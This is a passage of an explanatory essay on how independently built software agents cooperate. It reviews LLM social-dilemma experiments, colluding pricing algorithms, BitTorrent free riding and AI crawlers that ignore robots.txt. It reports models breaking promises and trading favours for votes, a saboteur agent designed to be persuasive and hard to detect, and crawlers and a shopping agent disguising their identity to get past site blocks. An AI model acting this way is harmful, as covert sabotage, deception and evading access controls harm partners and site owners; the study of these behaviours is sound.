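| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own recent dealings | 0.321 | not calculated |
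| Reputation, also showing the dealings of its past partners | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With no mechanism, every model defected nearly all the time except GPT-4o, the oldest. It cooperated in about half its decisions, but less often in the public goods game.

The mechanisms differed much more in practice than in theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each family of mechanisms can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation can do this only if another round is likely enough. In every case, the proof relies on a threat like permanent retaliation, in which agents return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. For reputation, the full result requires the longer records. With the shorter ones, Tewolde and colleagues prove only a weaker version,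 in which some threats may not be credible.

Yet the models cooperated less with the longer records. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that agents find some mechanisms easier to understand than others. A contract states how the payoffs change, and with a mediator, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a record, the agent has to interpret one history and guess how its partner will interpret another history. The agents also had no shared rule for judging histories, such as Kandori's good and bad labels.

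The models used the records in ways that would have deterred few defectors. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also cooperated more under the reputation mechanism when another round was less likely, although a shorter expected game should make defection more attractive.

Agents can gain unequally even when their average score is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have scored under full cooperation. Claude scored only 0.557, though this was still better than under universal defection. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under this mechanism, and its principals would have had reason to complain about how it shared the gains.

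### What the software enforced

Contracts and mediators did best partly because the experimenters' software executed them perfectly. No agent could sign a contract and then refuse to pay, or persuade a mediator to abandon its plan. The scores of 0.801 and 0.695 therefore measure how well models use an enforcer that already exists. Many models broke supply contracts when Sajja and colleagues left them free to do so.

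Repeated play is closer to what agents could manage by themselves, since an agent could punish a partner only through its own later moves. But the software still kept the same partners together and reported every move correctly. A reputation system would also need someone to keep the records, and it scored lower than repeated play.

Every agent in these tests was also told to maximise its own points, so agents from different developers still had the same kind of goal. Real firms' goals can differ more, as when a haulier wants reliable slots and a manufacturer wants low stocks. The points had no value to any principal. The prompts also stated every payoff, whereas an agent booking slots for a real firm would have to work out that it faces a dilemma and then estimate what the other firms stand to gain.

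### Selection for higher earners

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switch to models that earn more. All models start with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, a model's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. A model's earnings change as the mix of partners changes.

Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperates, and the average score falls from 0.072 to 0.021. With a mechanism, selection favors cooperation instead. Under the mediator described earlier, an agent that does not delegate gets at most 1 against a partner that does, while two delegating agents get 2 each, so models that account for this in their reasoning score higher and become more common.

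High early earnings may not last. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was the second-highest earner at first and the second-lowest by the end, probably because the partners it profited from had become rarer.

The scores close to 1 come from populations that have lost much of their variety, so they are weak evidence of whether diverse agents cooperate. Under mediation, a GPT-4o agent facing the final population would score only about 0.25. Real principals also choose models for price, speed and skill at other tasks. Qwen was the cheapest model in the test, so many firms might keep using it even if it cooperated badly.

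### Differences between developers' models

Models from different developers can behave very differently in the same game. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.32 tokens to every member of the group. As before, the agents were prompted to maximise their own earnings.

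The table covers groups of copies of a single model. The percentages are the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything, and the figures in brackets are average contributions out of 20. Two of the experiments appear to have used the same conditions, with no messages and no manager.

| Model | No messages, first experiment | No messages, second experiment | Public and private messages |
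|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% (9.95) | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (10.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% (12.0) | 55.5% (5.6) | 93% (18.5) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% (8.4) | 97% (9.7) | 100% (15.1) |
| Grok 3 | 16% (1.5) | 4.5% (0.4) | 95% (19.0) |
| Qwen Plus | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 62% (5.7) |

Cooperation rates without messages ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, though Claude reached 100 per cent by giving half its tokens. Gemini and DeepSeek swapped ranks between the two experiments. Seyedin and colleagues ran at most five trials per condition and don't report how much the results varied, so only the highest and lowest rates look reliable.

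Even extreme behavior depends on the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games but always contributed something in the repeated game here, although it was prompted to look after itself in both. The repeated rounds or the wording of the prompts may explain the difference. A firm that wants to know how a supplier's agent will behave would learn little from the agent's score in another game.

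Average cooperation rose from 59 to 92 per cent when agents could send public messages, even though the messages were not binding. Qwen still cooperated less than the others. Private messages alone raised the average to only 70 per cent, and Gemini cooperated less with them than with no messages at all. When Qwen could send both kinds of message, it broke about a fifth of its promises.

Seyedin and colleagues then formed six groups of five different models, each leaving out one of the six models. These groups could exchange messages but had no manager. The group without Qwen cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time, while the five groups with Qwen cooperated between 80.5 and 90 per cent of the time. In the groups with both Qwen and Grok, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round.

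Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector but not two. They base this on a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, which cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time. But the mixed group without Grok also had only one habitual defector, and it cooperated 85.5 per cent of the time, less often than two of the groups with both defectors. The identity of the other members may matter as much as the number of defectors. Each of these figures comes from only two trials.

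A single agent can do far more damage when someone designs it to. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) placed one uncooperative agent among four that shared a resource such as a fishery. The agents could talk to each other and choose how much to take. Before the game, software drew up a plan for the uncooperative agent and scored the plan partly on how persuasive and how hard to detect it was. Groups of GPT-4.1-mini agents kept the resource going for all 12 rounds in every run without the uncooperative agent. When it was present, the resource lasted about five rounds on average and never all 12.

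Even without a saboteur, groups of Llama-3.3-70B preserved the resource to the end in only a fifth of runs, and groups of Mistral-7B never did. An agent that sees a shared resource shrinking therefore can't infer that somebody is cheating, since its partners may be bad at managing it.

### Appointed managers

One way to control defectors is to put a member of the group in charge. In further experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, one agent served as manager and saw each member's contribution, while the others saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to ten tokens on punishment and up to ten more on rewards. Each token spent took three tokens from the target or gave it three.

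In groups made up of copies of a single model, Grok's cooperation rate was 100 per cent under a manager, compared with 16 per cent in the first experiment. Qwen's was between 56 and 76 per cent, compared with 0 per cent. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increases to enforcement, but the managed groups could also exchange messages, unlike those in the first experiment. With messages and no manager, Grok's rate was 95 per cent and Qwen's was 62 per cent. The manager therefore raised Grok's cooperation only slightly, and it is unclear whether it raised Qwen's at all.

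The mixed groups allow a fairer comparison because they could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, all six combinations cooperated 99 to 100 per cent of the time. For the groups that included Qwen, this was 9 to 19.5 percentage points more than without a manager.

Managers could also lead agents from another developer. Qwen workers contributed in 91 to 95 per cent of their decisions under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. Claude workers always contributed, but gave an average of 19.9 tokens under Grok and 10 under Qwen. Seyedin and colleagues record no punishments or rewards in any of these pairings, so the managers must have influenced workers through their messages or the possibility of punishment.

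Electing a manager gave the agents something new to compete for. When the post paid five extra tokens per round, copies of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began privately offering favours in return for votes. Claude and Qwen had done so even without the salary. Agents kept only 18 per cent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to the end. Mixed groups replaced their manager in four of 48 elections. Managers usually kept the post because opposing votes were split among several candidates.

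Within its group, the manager was a central authority. The software gave it accurate information and the power to take tokens, and no worker could leave. The experiments show how models behave once such an authority exists, but they don't show whether separate companies would agree to create one or accept its decisions.

### Whether models respond to incentives

Enforcement works by changing what an agent stands to gain or lose, so it works only on agents that respond to such changes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether five models respond this way: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They chose the kind of models firms might plausibly use to run many agents.

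Six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all of it with probability *p*.

If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each ends up with 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when *p* is above 1/2.

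In groups made up of copies of the same model, Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen contributed nearly the same amount at every positive level of risk. Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, when contributing lowers the player's own payoff and helps nobody. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target half the time when the risk was 90 per cent and never when it was 10 per cent.

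The original prompts didn't tell the agents what to aim for. In another version, Huynh and colleagues used more neutral wording and told each agent that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows average total contributions per agent.

| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
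| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group on average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Neutral wording alone made little difference at zero risk, so the stated goal caused most of the change there. Claude and Gemini then distinguished between no risk and some risk, but not between low and high risk, which strong risk aversion could explain. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk.

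In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which of two strategies had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk. Their contributions in the game hardly changed with the risk, so a lack of understanding doesn't fully explain how they played.

Agents like these could make a carefully calibrated sanction less effective. At the dock, a perfectly reliable sanction of 1.1 makes defection unprofitable and one of 0.9 doesn't, but an agent that notices only whether there is a sanction might respond to both in the same way. Its fixed habits may make it cooperate more than its interests require, or keep defecting when cooperation would serve it better. Because one sentence about the goal had such a large effect at zero risk, a principal can change its agent's behaviour without changing the model.

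Fixed contribution habits can also cause mixed groups to fail. Gemini contributed exactly 2 units in almost every round, and groups of Gemini agents always reached the target. Qwen typically contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. If five Gemini agents share a pool with one such Qwen agent, the pool falls short at 118 units and all six risk losing their savings. Such groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Claude and Grok tended to contribute more than their share, so groups of either could make up for Qwen's shortfall.

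Habits that are harmless when a model interacts with its own copies may still cause a mixed group to fail. Developers who test an agent only against copies of itself wouldn't discover this. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92 per cent of the 323 failed mixed groups containing Qwen would have succeeded if Qwen had contributed 2 units whenever it contributed nothing in the last round, assuming no other agent changed its moves.

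### Different goals and larger groups

Agents in a deployed system will have different developers and different instructions. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, varied both. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Some prompts asked for a selfish strategy and others for one that served the group. Each model described its strategy in words, then turned it into code. The researchers could test hundreds of agents because they ran this code instead of consulting a model in every round.

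In the public goods game, the instruction affected cooperation more than the developer did. Across all possible histories of the other players' moves, Claude's group-minded strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time and its selfish ones 8 per cent. The figures were 67 and 9 per cent for GPT, and 39 and 14 per cent for Gemini. Choosing a model from the most considerate developer would therefore give little protection against a customer that asks for selfish behaviour.

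The same request still produced different strategies from different developers' models. Gemini's group-minded strategies tended to cooperate only if all three other players had done so in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's often required only one to have done so. In a game with a shared resource, groups of 64 Gemini agents achieved only about half the possible gains even when every agent had group-minded instructions.

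Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, who tended to copy the model and type of instruction chosen by users whose agents earned more. The agents played in groups of 4 or 64 and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Scores range from 0 per cent, the lowest possible total payoff, to 100 per cent, the highest.

| Game | Score in groups of 4 | Score in groups of 64 | Users with group-minded instructions, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded instructions, groups of 64 |
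|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Part of the difference in the public goods game comes from the payoffs. A contributed unit returns half a unit to its contributor in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64, so a contributor loses almost twice as much per unit in the larger group. Chance also helps small groups, because some groups of four consist entirely of group-minded agents, which earn well and are then imitated. Nearly every group of 64 has a similar mix of selfish and group-minded agents, and the selfish ones earn more.

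Huynh and colleagues found a related effect when they varied the population size but kept groups at six. If the whole population is one group, everybody shares the same pool, so whoever contributes least earns most, and selection favours Qwen. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups of the selected models reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if a model is chosen at random. In a population of 30 that forms many random groups, agents in failing groups lose out to agents in other groups. Selection then favours Gemini, which contributes exactly its share, when the risk is 50 or 90 per cent.

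Imitation by users doesn't replace enforcement. It spread cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' simulations because the mechanisms already made cooperating profitable. Willis and colleagues' agents couldn't single out a defector, and in large groups imitation made selfish instructions more common.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Copies of one model may have an advantage over strangers, because each can expect the other to choose as it does. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues found some evidence that copies behave alike. They placed 625 copies of Llama 4 on a grid, where each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. The share of rounds in which an agent cooperated varied less among the copies than among people in the same experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared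 with 0.17.

This supports the earlier suggestion that defectors might cluster by developer. But copies in different positions in a network can evidently behave quite differently. In a network where agents had between two and 16 neighbours, the standard deviation was 0.15 for the copies and 0.16 for people.

In similarity-based cooperation, an agent cooperates because its partner is similar to it. If an agent believes that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability *m*, its expected payoffs are the same as against a partner that predicts its choice with accuracy *m*. Cooperating at the dock is then at least as good as defecting if *m* is 3/4 or more. This reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what others will choose. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will still defect, because its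 choice doesn't change its partner's.

In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that similarity can support cooperation between agents that can't read each other's code. In their model, two agents see a single number that measures how differently their programs behave, and each cooperates if the number is low enough. If one developer secretly changes its program to defect, the number rises and the other program defects too. The number gives agents some of the benefit of reading each other's code, but it deters defection only if it depends on how they actually behave.

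Current language models don't seem to check whether evidence of their similarity to a partner is meaningful. Tewolde describes experiments from a recent preprint, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, in which models received a score for how similar they were to a partner. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, and it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. Models also tended to overestimate their similarity to other models.

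An arbitrary score doesn't change when an agent starts to defect, so it cannot deter defection. It can also make agents easier to exploit. A defector that controlled the scores could report a close match, which would make its partner more likely to cooperate and end up with 0.

If similarity scores reflect a shared developer or similar code, a mixed market will split into groups of agents that mostly cooperate among themselves. Yet two agents with completely different designs may both book only the slots they need whenever the other does. A useful score would have to measure this similarity in behavior, so someone would have to test both agents and make sure that each behaves the same way outside the test as in it.

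The required similarity also rises to 5/6 for an agent that would get 5 by defecting against a cooperator. If the true similarity is 0.8, that agent doesn't have enough reason to cooperate, but its partner does. A partner that knows this has no reason to expect the agent to make the same choice.

### Pricing algorithms that collude

Sellers that jointly keep prices high face the same dilemma as the firms at the dock, except that buyers benefit when cooperation fails.

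Simple learning programs can solve this dilemma by themselves. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes 2020 simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which independent programs set prices in a repeated market. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action will eventually earn in each situation. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

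These simulations are strong evidence that software can sustain cooperation without an authority, but the conditions were favourable. Idowu and colleagues note that collusion is easier when a small set of firms meet repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish a firm that cheats. High barriers to entry also help. An open market, where agents come and go under new names, has few of these conditions. Calvano and colleagues' programs also shared a single learning method, so their success doesn't show that differently designed sellers would sustain cooperation too.

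According to the theory of repeated games, differences between sellers should make collusion more fragile. Whether high prices last depends on the seller that is least patient or has the most to gain from undercutting. A program that never learns to respond to a price cut also gives its rivals a reason to make one. Different programs can still sustain collusion if they are all patient enough.

Idowu and colleagues cite research on a comparable case in a human market. Three established French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans that would have drawn customers away from their expensive ones. After a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, the other three launched low-cost brands of their own. Free Mobile had no expensive mobile plans to protect, so it had less reason to keep to the arrangement. Because the operators differed in their commercial interests, the case can't show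 what a difference in software alone would do.

Penalties can also break up collusion. In simulations that Idowu and colleagues describe, Chica and colleagues (2024) changed the learning rule of pricing programs to penalize any program that charged more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to nothing as they raised the penalty. Like Long's sovereign, this penalty acted directly on what the agents learned from, and a regulator would need power over competing firms to insert it into their software.

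Buyers without such power can still weaken a cartel by changing what sellers see. Under sealed bidding, a seller can undercut the agreed price and win a contract before the others notice, which makes the agreement harder to enforce. Publishing every haulier's prices could help the hauliers keep them high, even though publishing every firm's bookings would help the firms at the dock catch hoarders.

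## File sharing and web crawling as tests of independently built software

Most of the evidence on language models comes from laboratory games. File sharing and web crawling provide evidence from real use, where programs written by many developers must interact and nobody controls them all.

### How BitTorrent clients reward uploading

BitTorrent distributes large files by having people who want the same file send one another pieces of it, so the publisher doesn't have to supply every copy. Uploading uses a person's connection and helps only others, so each person would rather download without uploading. BitTorrent's designer explained in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) how a client, the program each person runs, deals with this.

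1. The client gets a small file from the publisher that lists a fingerprint for every piece. It can then check each piece itself, so nobody can pass off junk as part of the file.
2. It asks a server, called a tracker, for the addresses of others who want the file. The tracker replies with a random list and leaves the rest to the clients.
3. The client downloads from anyone who will send. By default it uploads to four others at a time. Every ten seconds it chooses those that have recently sent it data fastest, and stops uploading to the rest.
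4. It also uploads to one client regardless of what that client has sent, and picks a different one every 30 seconds. This gives newcomers a start and helps the client find better partners.
5. If a partner sends nothing for over a minute, the client stops uploading to it, except when its turn comes up in step 4.

File-sharing clients reciprocate in rounds of ten seconds. A 700-megabyte file takes about two hours to download at 100 kilobytes per second, or 700 rounds. A client that stops uploading can lose its partners in the next round. An uploader that sends 20 kilobytes per second to a stranger for 30 seconds risks only 600 kilobytes.

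But a client that has the whole file no longer needs anything from other clients. Cohen observed that people frequently stopped uploading as soon as their downloads finished. Those who keep uploading, called seeders, get nothing in return. The protocol also doesn't specify how a client chooses whom to upload to, so a developer can write a client that communicates correctly with all the others but never reciprocates.

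### Clients that uploaded nothing

*Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher, Moore and colleagues, 2006) presented such a client, BitThief, which never contributed any real data. Schmid, one of its developers, reported in *On Thieves and Terrorists in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (2007) that every test download finished. BitThief repeatedly requested more addresses from the tracker and connected to as many clients as it could. It was fast when there were many seeders but slower when there was a single fast seeder, because the other clients were then busy trading among themselves.

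Extra connections help because clients upload to strangers. If each ordinary client is connected to 50 others and always gives one of them a free upload, it also receives about one free upload at any time, while a client connected to 250 others receives about five.

In *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, Sirivianos, Park and colleagues modified an existing client to work this way. It beat an ordinary client in 12 of 15 public swarms (groups of clients that share one file). They then ran swarms of about 300 clients with equal connection speeds and varied the share of free riders. The table shows average download times in seconds.

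| Share of free riders | Free riders | Ordinary clients |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 |
| 10% | 823 | 872 |
| 40% | 1,299 | 1,290 |
| 60% | 1,720 | 1,581 |

Free riders downloaded faster than ordinary clients when they were rare, but lost that advantage when they made up about 40 per cent of the swarm. In the swarm with 60 per cent free riders, the ordinary clients found one another and traded, while the free riders competed for a shrinking number of free turns. Reciprocity therefore limited defection, but only after everybody's downloads had become much slower. If people cared only about speed, free riding might spread until downloads took about three quarters longer than in a swarm without it. People who also wanted to save their upload capacity would have a reason to free ride even beyond that point.

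Some free riders also disconnected and reconnected so that their partners would forget them. This increased their download time from 823 to 852 seconds when they made up a tenth of the swarm. Sirivianos and colleagues think the reconnections used up free turns that ordinary clients needed to find one another. The partners also lost little by forgetting, since the standard client judges others mainly by the last 20 seconds.

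### A client that uploaded as little as would pay

BitTyrant, a BitTorrent client that Piatek, Isdal and colleagues presented in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007), uploaded no more than it had to. An ordinary client splits its upload capacity equally among its current partners. In the paper's model, a client that sent each partner 100 kilobytes per second could cut this to 15 and be only 1 per cent less likely to get data back. A further cut to 10 would make getting data back about 40 per cent less likely.

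Levin, LaCurts and colleagues argue in *BitTorrent is an Auction* that BitTorrent isn't really tit-for-tat. A client uploads to the peers that send it data fastest and gives each an equal share of its upload bandwidth, so a peer needs to send only slightly faster than those the client rejects.

BitTyrant finds that amount by trial and error. It sends a partner 10 per cent less if the partner reciprocates for three rounds, and 20 per cent more if the partner stops reciprocating. It ranks partners by how much they send for each unit they require, then works down the list until its upload capacity runs out.

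Piatek and colleagues had BitTyrant and an ordinary client join 114 public swarms at the same time, with the same upload limit. BitTyrant's median download was 1.72 times as fast, and a quarter of its downloads were at least twice as fast.

They also tested swarms of 350 machines in which every client was BitTyrant. When the clients contributed their spare capacity, downloads were faster than with ordinary clients, because BitTyrant used fast connections better. When the fast clients held back any upload capacity that didn't speed up their own downloads, the average download time for clients with slow connections rose from 314 to 733 seconds. Even clients that could upload 100 kilobytes per second took 190 seconds instead of 108.

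### Why the network kept working

Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well "simply because most people use client software as-is". In two days in April 2006, they observed over 300,000 internet addresses using BitTorrent, and three clients accounted for 82 per cent of use. Schmid counted about a hundred addresses a day using BitThief. The developers of a few popular programs had decided for most people whether to cooperate.

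Those developers had reasons to leave uploading on. The most popular client, Azureus, had a 47 per cent share. If it had stopped uploading, nearly half of a typical swarm would have become free riders, and Sirivianos and colleagues' results suggest that Azureus's own users would have suffered. A developer with a hundred users faces no such deterrent. Concentration among developers can therefore encourage cooperation, somewhat as small group size does in Olson's argument, as long as users don't switch to a selfish program.

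The network also depended on generosity that its incentives did not require. Piatek and colleagues found that a small minority of people with fast connections uploaded much more than they received in return, which worked like a progressive tax. Most users benefited from this, so a fairer protocol would have had trouble attracting them. BitTyrant offered a way round this problem by having its clients recognise each other and switch to trading block for block, so a stricter form of reciprocity could spread without everyone adopting it at once.

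Piatek and colleagues describe an argument by Hales and Patarin that swarms with many generous members survive while selfish swarms die out, which would limit the damage from releasing a selfish client. This resembles the simulations in which agents in failing groups lost out to agents in other groups.

### Private trackers as a local authority

Reciprocity gives nobody a reason to seed. Some communities solve this with a private tracker, whose administrators give each member an account and record the ratio of uploads to downloads. They warn members whose ratio is too low, then block their downloads or expel them.

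Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues, in *Public and private BitTorrent communities*, measured 508,269 clients in two public and three private communities in late 2009.

| Community | Main sharing rule | Median download speed (kilobits per second) | Seeders per downloader | Median seeding time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay | None | 333 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| EZTV | None | 294 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
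| TVTorrents | No downloading without credit from uploads | 1,362 | 104.5 | 17.9 |
| TorrentLeech | Upload 40% of each file's size or seed for 24 hours | 1,030 | 25.4 | 16.8 |
| PolishTracker | Upload each file's full size or seed for 48 hours | 1,331 | 63.8 | 20.2 |

Members of the private communities seeded for much longer. Seeding times were similar across these communities despite their different rules, and Meulpolder and colleagues infer that enforcing a ratio matters more than its exact level. In TVTorrents, seeders were supplying nearly all the data within about two hours of a file's release, so the clients' own reciprocity hardly mattered after that.

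The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of enforcement on speed. People could join the private communities only by invitation, and some members of such communities rent dedicated servers, so they may have had faster connections and more commitment to begin with. The invitation requirement also helps make expulsion work as a sanction, because an expelled member can't simply open another account under a new name.

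Administrators can still be fooled because clients report their own uploads. When BitThief falsely reported uploading 1.4 times as much as it had downloaded, the trackers accepted the figure. Its downloads in those communities were about four times faster. By 2009, Amanshauser had written a thesis, *On the detection of cheating on private BitTorrent trackers*, about catching such clients.

Enforcement can also make participants do work that helps nobody. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *User behaviors in private BitTorrent communities*, studied CHDBits, where members had to keep an upload-to-download ratio of at least 0.7. The median member had spent 70 days downloading and 1,100 days seeding, counting each file separately. Yet about 80 per cent of the active swarms had no downloaders, so their seeders had nobody to upload to. This is hard to avoid because every byte one member uploads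 is downloaded by another, so unless the administrators hand out extra credit, some members can run a surplus only if others run a deficit. Members therefore compete to upload, and those with slow connections wait longest for a chance.

A private tracker has the powers of a central authority over its members' accounts, but anyone can leave and use a public tracker instead. Its rules don't affect the rest of the network.

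### A file that asks crawlers to stay away

A web crawler is a program that automatically visits websites and copies their pages, for instance to build a search engine or train a language model. A site can publish a text file called robots.txt that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. The file might allow Google's search crawler but disallow GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI.

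The RFC Editor's *RFC 9309* (2022), the standard for these files, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and says the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Such a file does only one of an authority's jobs, which is to state what counts as a violation. It doesn't identify visitors, record what they do or impose a sanction. A crawler's name is just text that it sends with each request, so it can give another crawler's name or pretend to be a person's browser.

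Even the definition of a violation is incomplete. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) distinguishes crawlers that gather training data, those that supply AI search engines and those that fetch a page because a user has asked a question. A site may welcome one kind and not another. But 64.1 per cent of the robots.txt files in the sample contained only rules that applied to all crawlers, so they couldn't set different rules for different purposes.

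Search engines used to have an obvious reason to respect a site's wishes, because sites let them copy pages in return for visitors. AI systems that answer questions directly weaken that exchange. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for adding consent and payment terms to websites, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 Americans' browsing in March 2025. When a search page included an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits and on a source within the summary in 1 per cent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and people may ask different kinds of question when summaries appear.

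Sites have responded with more restrictions. *terms.txt* reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text restricted for AI crawlers in the training collections it discusses rose from almost none to over 5 per cent, and to over a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites. However, sites disagree about whether to allow these crawlers. GPTBot is the AI crawler they most often explicitly refuse, and also the one they most often explicitly allow.

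### Which crawlers obey

Compliance depends on how much a site asks crawlers to give up. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested crawlers with three increasingly strict robots.txt files and scored their compliance from 0 to 1. AI search crawlers scored 0.895 when asked to wait 30 seconds between pages, 0.673 when limited to certain pages, and 0.348 when most crawlers were asked to stay away altogether.

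Other evidence is more favourable to the largest developers. *Web Crawler Restrictions* cites a test in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, obeyed the files as written. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which major AI crawlers generally complied well, and another study in which AI bots complied only moderately. These findings are compatible, because one company's training-data crawler may obey the files while other companies' search crawlers ignore them.

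All such measurements sort visitors by the names they give, which can be false. A scraper that falsely calls itself GPTBot makes OpenAI look disobedient, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* notes that spoofing explains some of the recorded violations. A crawler that passes for a person's browser doesn't appear in the figures at all, so the operators with the most to hide are the hardest to count. The figures can therefore overstate or understate an operator's violations.

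### Disputes over hidden identity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers. Cloudflare runs a content-delivery network, which delivers pages for websites and filters their visitors. It had set up new sites that no search engine listed and added files to them disallowing all crawlers. When it asked Perplexity's service about the sites, the answers described their contents. Cloudflare also claimed that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests came from a program that was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept changing its address.

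Perplexity replied that its assistant is more like a user's browser than a crawler, because it fetches a page only when the user's question requires it. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

Cloudflare's test can't settle the disagreement because Cloudflare's own questions triggered the requests. If its account is accurate, the test shows that Perplexity obtained pages from sites that had refused all crawlers. The companies still dispute whether such a refusal covers a program acting on one person's question. That dispute is about the rule, like the firms' disagreement over reserve slots. Both companies also had money at stake; Cloudflare, for instance, sells protection against unwanted crawlers.

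Amazon sued Perplexity that November over an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop for its user. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts while posing as an ordinary browser, and that Perplexity had released an update to get around Amazon's attempt to block it. Perplexity argued that the agent acts on the customer's instructions and should have the same access as the customer. It accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing ads to shoppers.

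Here the agent works for Amazon's own customer, so knowing whom it works for would not resolve the conflict. Amazon wants to know when an agent is present so it can decide whether to admit it. An agent that expects to be refused has a reason not to reveal itself.

### What websites can do about it

**Signed identification** makes impersonation harder. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator publishes a cryptographic key and the crawler signs each request, so a site can check which operator sent it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. Each site still decides which crawlers to admit. But signing is voluntary, and an operator will do it only if it gets the crawler better treatment than hiding its identity would.

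Suppose a page is worth 10 cents to a crawler's operator, and the site charges signed crawlers 2 cents. Signing earns the operator 8 cents. Hiding earns it 10 cents times the chance of getting through, so signing earns more if the site catches more than a fifth of disguised crawlers. If the site refuses every signed crawler, signing earns nothing, and hiding earns more whenever it has any chance of success and costs nothing to try. A site that wants crawlers to identify themselves honestly therefore has to offer them something in return.

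**Blocking** withholds the page itself. A single site has little information about what a crawler does elsewhere, but a content-delivery network can compare traffic across all its customers and recognise a disguised crawler by its pattern of requests. Cloudflare, which says it serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It also removed Perplexity from its list of verified crawlers after their dispute. Sites can change these settings, but many will keep the defaults, as BitTorrent's users did. This gives the network much of the power over who gets access, and it may block legitimate visitors by mistake.

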